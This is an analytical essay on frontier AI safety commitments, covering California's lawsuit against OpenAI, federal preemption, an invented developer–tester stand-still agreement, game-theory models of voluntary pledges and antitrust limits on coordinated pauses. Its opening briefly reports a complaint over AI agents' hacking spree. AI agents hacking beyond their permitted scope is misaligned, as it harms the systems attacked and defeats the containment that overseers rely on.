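| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Attorney General Rob Bonta had wanted details of every incident the company knew about.

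The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that under SB 53 the state can only seek a fine when a company breaks its framework. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place, so the state can use both.

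The two main claims would affect companies' promises differently. The claim about misleading assurances has the same drawback as SB 53, since a company that says nothing about its monitoring can't mislead anyone about it. But a public nuisance is a danger to the community, so OpenAI could be liable for one even if it had never published a safety policy. If that claim succeeds, other developers will have a reason to contain their agents whether or not they have promised to, and less to gain from keeping quiet.

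### A political framework as a term sheet

The state laws may not last in their present form. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In a four-page framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws.

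Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the framework "President Donald Trump's term sheet". *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) argues that critics who dismissed the document as empty had overlooked how specific it was. Each of its seven sections takes a position on a current dispute in Congress. The president's endorsement of protections for children, for example, affects the fate of several named bills. More than thirty organisations wrote to Congress in support. Chilson accepts that the four pages will not produce a law by themselves, but thinks they could set the direction of federal policy for a generation if Congress follows them.

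Chilson also denies that overriding state laws would give AI companies immunity. The framework would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those on negligence, and remove new duties that states impose specifically on AI developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would presumably be at risk. California's suit against OpenAI might survive, since it relies on general laws.

Comparing the framework to a term sheet slightly overstates how much had been agreed. Chilson describes term sheets as documents in which the parties to a deal outline what they want, but a founder and an investor usually sign one only after they have agreed on the main terms. The framework was closer to an opening offer, because Congress had agreed to none of it and has no duty to negotiate towards it. One of the framework's central requests was that Congress override stronger state laws, but according to Transformer, none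 of the three major proposals in December to regulate frontier AI would do so. Congress may still follow the framework on other subjects, such as child safety, so this is evidence against only part of Chilson's prediction.

In *Too Much Order, Too Soon*, an International Center for Law & Economics reply to Chilson, Jeffrey Depp concedes that a non-binding political document can have real economic effects before Congress passes anything. Company boards, lawyers, investors and large customers try to guess what the rules will be, and a White House statement leads them to the same guess. But Depp doubts that these effects are beneficial.

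Depp objects that they may all guess wrong together. In a fast-moving industry, a political framework can create "the wrong kind of certainty" and steer money towards whatever officials currently consider responsible AI. Depp would rather leave more to market discipline, and cites Anthropic, which restricted one of its models before release although no law required it.

A developer that expected Congress to override New York's law might have put off hiring the people it needs to comply. That developer would now be unprepared, because the law is due to take effect in January 2027 and no federal statute displaces it. An investor who expected the same and turned down a start-up selling compliance software would have made a similar mistake.

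Depp's alternative is less convincing. Customers can reward a careful developer only if they know which developers are careful, and companies have often published safety information late or in vague terms. Laws such as SB 53 help by requiring reports and penalising false ones. Anthropic's restraint is also an incomplete example, because in June the government used export controls to take two of the company's models off the market until their security improved.

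## A safety commitment drafted like a term sheet

Under laws such as SB 53, developers still write most of their own promises, so the wording matters. The invented agreement below sets out a safety commitment using the clauses of a term sheet. Both parties are fictional. Corvane is the developer from earlier examples, and Aldgate is a non-profit that tests AI models.

### An invented agreement between a developer and a tester

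1. *Counterparty.* Corvane makes these promises to Aldgate. In return, Aldgate will test Corvane's models at its own expense and finish on time. Aldgate may not excuse a breach without announcing it.
2. *Settled terms.* The full contract will require Corvane to withhold any model that fails either of two attached tests, one for help with biological weapons and one for hacking, until Aldgate confirms that the safeguards work.
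3. *Trigger.* The stand-still starts when Corvane gives Aldgate a complete copy of a new model. Corvane must do this for every model that scores higher on either test than its best released model, before anyone outside the company uses it.
4. *Stand-still.* For 45 days Corvane will not release the model to anyone else. For the first 14 days it will not use the model to improve other models either.
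5. *Exclusivity.* Corvane will not look for a more lenient evaluator to replace Aldgate. It may hire extra testers if it gives Aldgate all their results.
6. *Confidentiality.* Aldgate will keep Corvane's technical secrets. It may always disclose the dates of a stand-still, any breach, and any attempt to interfere with its report.
7. *Expiry.* Each stand-still ends on day 45, whatever the tests find. The agreement ends after 180 days, and the parties may renew it once.
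8. *Deadline.* Both sides will negotiate in good faith to sign a two-year contract, on the terms in clause 2, before the agreement ends.
9. *Deposit.* Corvane places $150 million with a bank. If an arbitrator finds that it broke clause 3, 4 or 5, the money goes to a research fund. Otherwise Corvane gets it back.

Clause 2 has no legal force until the parties sign the full contract. The other clauses bind both sides at once.

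| Clause | What it copies | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The investor | Aldgate has no money at stake, so it needs a duty not to ignore breaches |
| Settled terms | Price and board seats | Test results take the place of commercial terms |
| Trigger | The date the company accepts the term sheet | The model may not exist yet, so the clock starts on delivery |
| Stand-still | The limits on foreign investors awaiting clearance | It restricts a release instead of an investor's control |
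| Exclusivity | The no-shop | It allows extra testers, because they make the check stronger |
| Confidentiality | The company's duty to keep the terms secret | It mainly binds the tester, and it leaves breaches public |
| Expiry | The end date of the no-shop | Each model has its own end date, as does the whole agreement |
| Deadline | The planned closing | The parties need a later contract that both want |
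| Deposit | Escrows and break-up fees in acquisitions | The money goes to an outsider, so that Aldgate does not profit from finding a breach |

A general duty of good faith could not replace clauses 3 and 5. According to *Designing and Enforcing Preliminary Agreements*, good faith under American law forbids lying about important facts but does not require a negotiator to reveal private information. Courts also disagree about whether it rules out talks with competing bidders. Without those clauses, Corvane might be able to keep a bad test result to itself, or look for a friendlier tester, and still claim to be negotiating in good faith.

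The trigger also needs to be defined carefully. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter defines neither the kind of project nor how close it has to be. A delivery date is much harder to argue about, although Corvane could still test a model carelessly and conclude that it did not have to deliver the model.

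A court might not enforce the deposit. American judges generally refuse to enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and Aldgate would lose little money if Corvane released a model early. The parties could tie the deposit to the cost of emergency testing after an early release, but that would probably justify much less than $150 million. A statute could authorise a larger sum.

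The deadline is the weakest clause, because Corvane would be negotiating for tighter restrictions on itself. It might want the contract if large customers or insurers asked for one. Otherwise it could let the 180 days run out without breaking any binding promise, except perhaps the duty of good faith.

The 14-day rule in clause 4 copies a real one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's measures as voluntary and unilateral "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise. Anthropic's stand-still is unusually specific, but because it is unilateral, the company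 could shorten it without a counterparty's consent.

### When it pays to keep the promise

A developer that cared only about money would keep its promise if:

*cost of waiting < chance of detection × (deposit + lost reputation and future cooperation)*

Suppose each day of delay costs Corvane $5 million in lost business, so a 45-day delay costs $225 million. If Corvane breaks the promise and Aldgate finds out, Corvane loses the $150 million deposit and, say, another $200 million because customers, recruits and testers trust it less. If detection is certain, Corvane waits, because the delay costs less than the $350 million it would lose by breaking the promise. A year's delay would cost $1.825 billion, so Corvane would break a promise to wait that long even if it was sure to be caught.

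| Situation | Cost of the remaining wait | Expected cost of a breach | Does Corvane wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain detection | $225 million | $350 million | Yes |
| 60% chance of detection | $225 million | $210 million | No |
| 60% chance, after 30 days of waiting | $75 million | $210 million | Yes |
| Certain detection, but a rival launches a similar model on day 10 and the daily cost rises to $12 million | $420 million | $350 million | No |
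| 60% chance, with the nearest rival far behind and a daily cost of $2 million | $90 million | $210 million | Yes |
| One-year wait, certain detection | $1.825 billion | $350 million | No |

At the start, Corvane waits only if the chance of detection is above about 64%. A public launch easily meets that threshold because everyone would notice it. Private access for one large customer, or use of the model inside the company, is much harder to detect, so the 14-day rule would need evaluators working inside Corvane.

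The temptation to break the pause shrinks as its end date approaches. After 30 days, waiting out the rest would cost only $75 million, and a 22% chance of detection is enough to deter a breach. An open-ended pause lacks this advantage, because a company that has waited a month may still have years to go.

A close race is the hardest case. If a rival launches on day 10, Corvane has 35 days of the stand-still left and breaks the promise once the daily cost rises above $10 million. Letting Corvane out whenever a rival launches would avoid the breach, but it would remove the protection when Corvane is most tempted to rush.

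The deposit costs an honest developer very little. If Corvane could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, locking up $150 million for 180 days costs it about $3.7 million. The wait costs far more, and the test does not explain why Corvane would agree to it. One possible reason is that Corvane would have spent some of those weeks testing anyway, which would make the real cost lower than $225 million.

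A company may also gain from showing restraint. When Anthropic announced the 14-day rule, it also said its next model would be six weeks late. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of a gain, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

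### Game models of voluntary commitments

The test above assumes that the behaviour of Corvane's rivals is fixed. In evolutionary game theory, rivals can respond, and strategies spread as players copy whoever is doing best. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to model an AI race.

Two developers race through about 100 steps towards a prize of 10,000 points. At each step, a developer can work safely and lose one point, or work unsafely and lose none. Working unsafely is also 1.5 times as fast in the main example. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie. But a developer that worked unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

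Suppose unsafe development has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and ignore the small sums the developers earn along the way. The prize is worth 100 points a step at the safe speed, so two safe developers get 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, which would give them 75 each, but they lose it half the time, so they average 37.5. Both would be better off working safely. However, an unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 points a step at the faster speed, and averages 75 after allowing for disasters, while the safe developer gets nothing. Each developer is therefore tempted to work unsafely whatever the other does.

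At this speed, the dilemma exists when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers learn to work safely without any rules. Below 33%, the two developers earn more on average by taking the risk. Punishing all unsafe work will therefore sometimes suppress risks that were worth taking, at least in the model. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) calls this over-regulation.

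Han and colleagues' solution is to punish only broken promises. Before the race, each developer can offer to work safely, and the commitment counts only if both accept. The model has five strategies:

- refuse to commit, and work unsafely;
- refuse to commit, but work safely anyway;
- commit, then cheat;
- commit and keep the promise, but leave cheats alone;
- commit, keep the promise and punish cheats.

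Developers using the last two strategies work unsafely if the other side will not commit, so their commitments depend on what their competitor does, a little like Anthropic's. The punishment is a loss of speed, which either the other developer or an outside institution imposes. A developer that punishes the other also slows itself down.

When punishment slows a cheat much more than it slows the punisher, the model produces the best outcome for the two developers at almost every level of risk. Developers that openly take risks dominate when the danger is low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that punish cheats dominate, and at higher risks most developers work safely without needing a commitment. But when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing, though weaker sanctions work less well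 in the dilemma zone.

For Corvane, the lesson is that the sanction matters more than the act of signing. Han and colleagues tested a sanction that slows the offender down. Forfeiting a $150 million deposit is not quite the same, because the developer can still win the race. Making an offender wait longer before its next release would be closer to that.

The model assumes that someone can reliably detect and punish cheating, which is the hardest part in practice. It also includes only two developers. Earlier work by the same group found similar results with more developers, except that the zone where developers choose safety on their own disappears as their number grows.

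The model's most serious omission is harm to the public. In the model, the careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. If a real disaster would kill people who had no share in the prize, some risks that are worth taking in the model would not be worth taking in reality. The model therefore gives better support for punishing broken promises than for leaving developers alone if they refuse to make any.

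### Whether rivals may agree on a delay

Competition law may forbid an agreement that would otherwise work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but they usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. A joint promise to delay new models could count as an agreement to limit output.

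A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the antitrust laws.

The risk depends heavily on who promises what to whom. Felstead assesses four designs for a coordinated pause, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

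| Design | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with each other to pause | Considerable |
| Each signs with the same auditor, and pauses if its own model or a rival's fails | Uncertain; objective tests might earn the rule of reason |
| A law requires the pause | None for obeying it |

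Corvane's agreement should be safer than the third design, because Corvane delays only its own model and promises nothing about a rival's. But if Aldgate signed identical contracts with four competitors, a plaintiff might argue that the competitors were using Aldgate to agree on a common delay. Corvane could reduce that risk by making its promise whether or not anyone else signed. But if its competitors then refused to wait, Corvane would have no protection like that of a lock-up.

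Precise terms can make the legal problem worse. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites Anthropic's view that a credible pause needs a trigger, an end and someone to settle disputes. But those details make a pause look more like an agreement among direct competitors about when to release products.

Developers may face an antitrust suit even without a written agreement. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that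 it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat these statements as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, though they do not deny that the safety concerns are genuine.

The consumers still have to prove that an agreement existed. But antitrust law can punish an understanding that no court would enforce as a contract, so a pledge could expose the companies to damages even if it is too loose to bind them.

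Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect themselves from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

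Narrower proposals look more promising. Felstead suggests amending a 1993 statute on joint research. The statute guarantees that courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would add an exception for safety pauses agreed through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". A 45-day stand-still with a written trigger would fit that description much better than a general slowdown. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would protect companies that share information or assistance to reduce risks from frontier models. Its wording seems to cover Corvane's test results but perhaps not an agreement to delay.

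The antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. Developers could ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department states how it would respond to a specific plan. One specialist warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. As Felstead points out, private plaintiffs can sue whatever guidance the department gives, so a favorable letter would not have stopped the four consumers from suing.

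### Lasting dangers, outsiders and empty renewals

Suppose Aldgate finds on day 40 that Corvane's model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Under clause 7, Corvane may still release the model five days later. The stand-still gives Corvane time to fix the problem and a government time to use whatever powers it has, but it does not protect against a danger that remains after it ends.

Many people who want AI to slow down want much longer delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. At Corvane's daily cost, a two-year delay would come to $3.65 billion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that might last decades, with governments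 tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres. No company would willingly pay a deposit large enough to secure a delay of either length. A short private agreement is better suited to checking one model at a time while legislators decide whether to require more.

Companies that do not sign can gain customers while Corvane waits, and its caution does not make their models safer. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A 45-day wait would use up about a quarter of that lead.

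How much outsiders gain in the long run depends on what the stand-still covers. If it delays only the release, Corvane's customers get each model 45 days late, but the delay does not grow because Corvane can work on the next model in the meantime. If it delays using each model to build the next, the delays add up. If Corvane produces four generations a year and cannot start one until it can use the last, a 14-day wait would reduce this to about three and a half. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would reduce it to two.

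A legal requirement would cover domestic competitors, and an international agreement could cover foreign ones. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, have asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The newsletter mentions the objection that the industry is asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. Each company could stop on its own, but it would bear all the losses from waiting while its rivals got most of the benefit.

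Corvane and Aldgate could make the agreement meaningless by repeatedly extending it instead of signing the full contract. Both might prefer this, since Corvane would avoid firmer duties and Aldgate would keep its access. Clause 7 allows only one renewal, but nothing stops them from signing a fresh agreement afterwards. They could at least promise to publish their last offers before renewing, so that outsiders could see which side had moved away from the settled terms.

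The stand-still could also last longer if the parties changed clause 7 to let Aldgate extend it. Eight periods would last 360 days and cost Corvane $1.8 billion. Each period would cost less than the $350 million Corvane would lose by breaching the agreement. A developer that looked only one period ahead would therefore keep waiting, but one that expected all eight would have a reason to breach on the first day.
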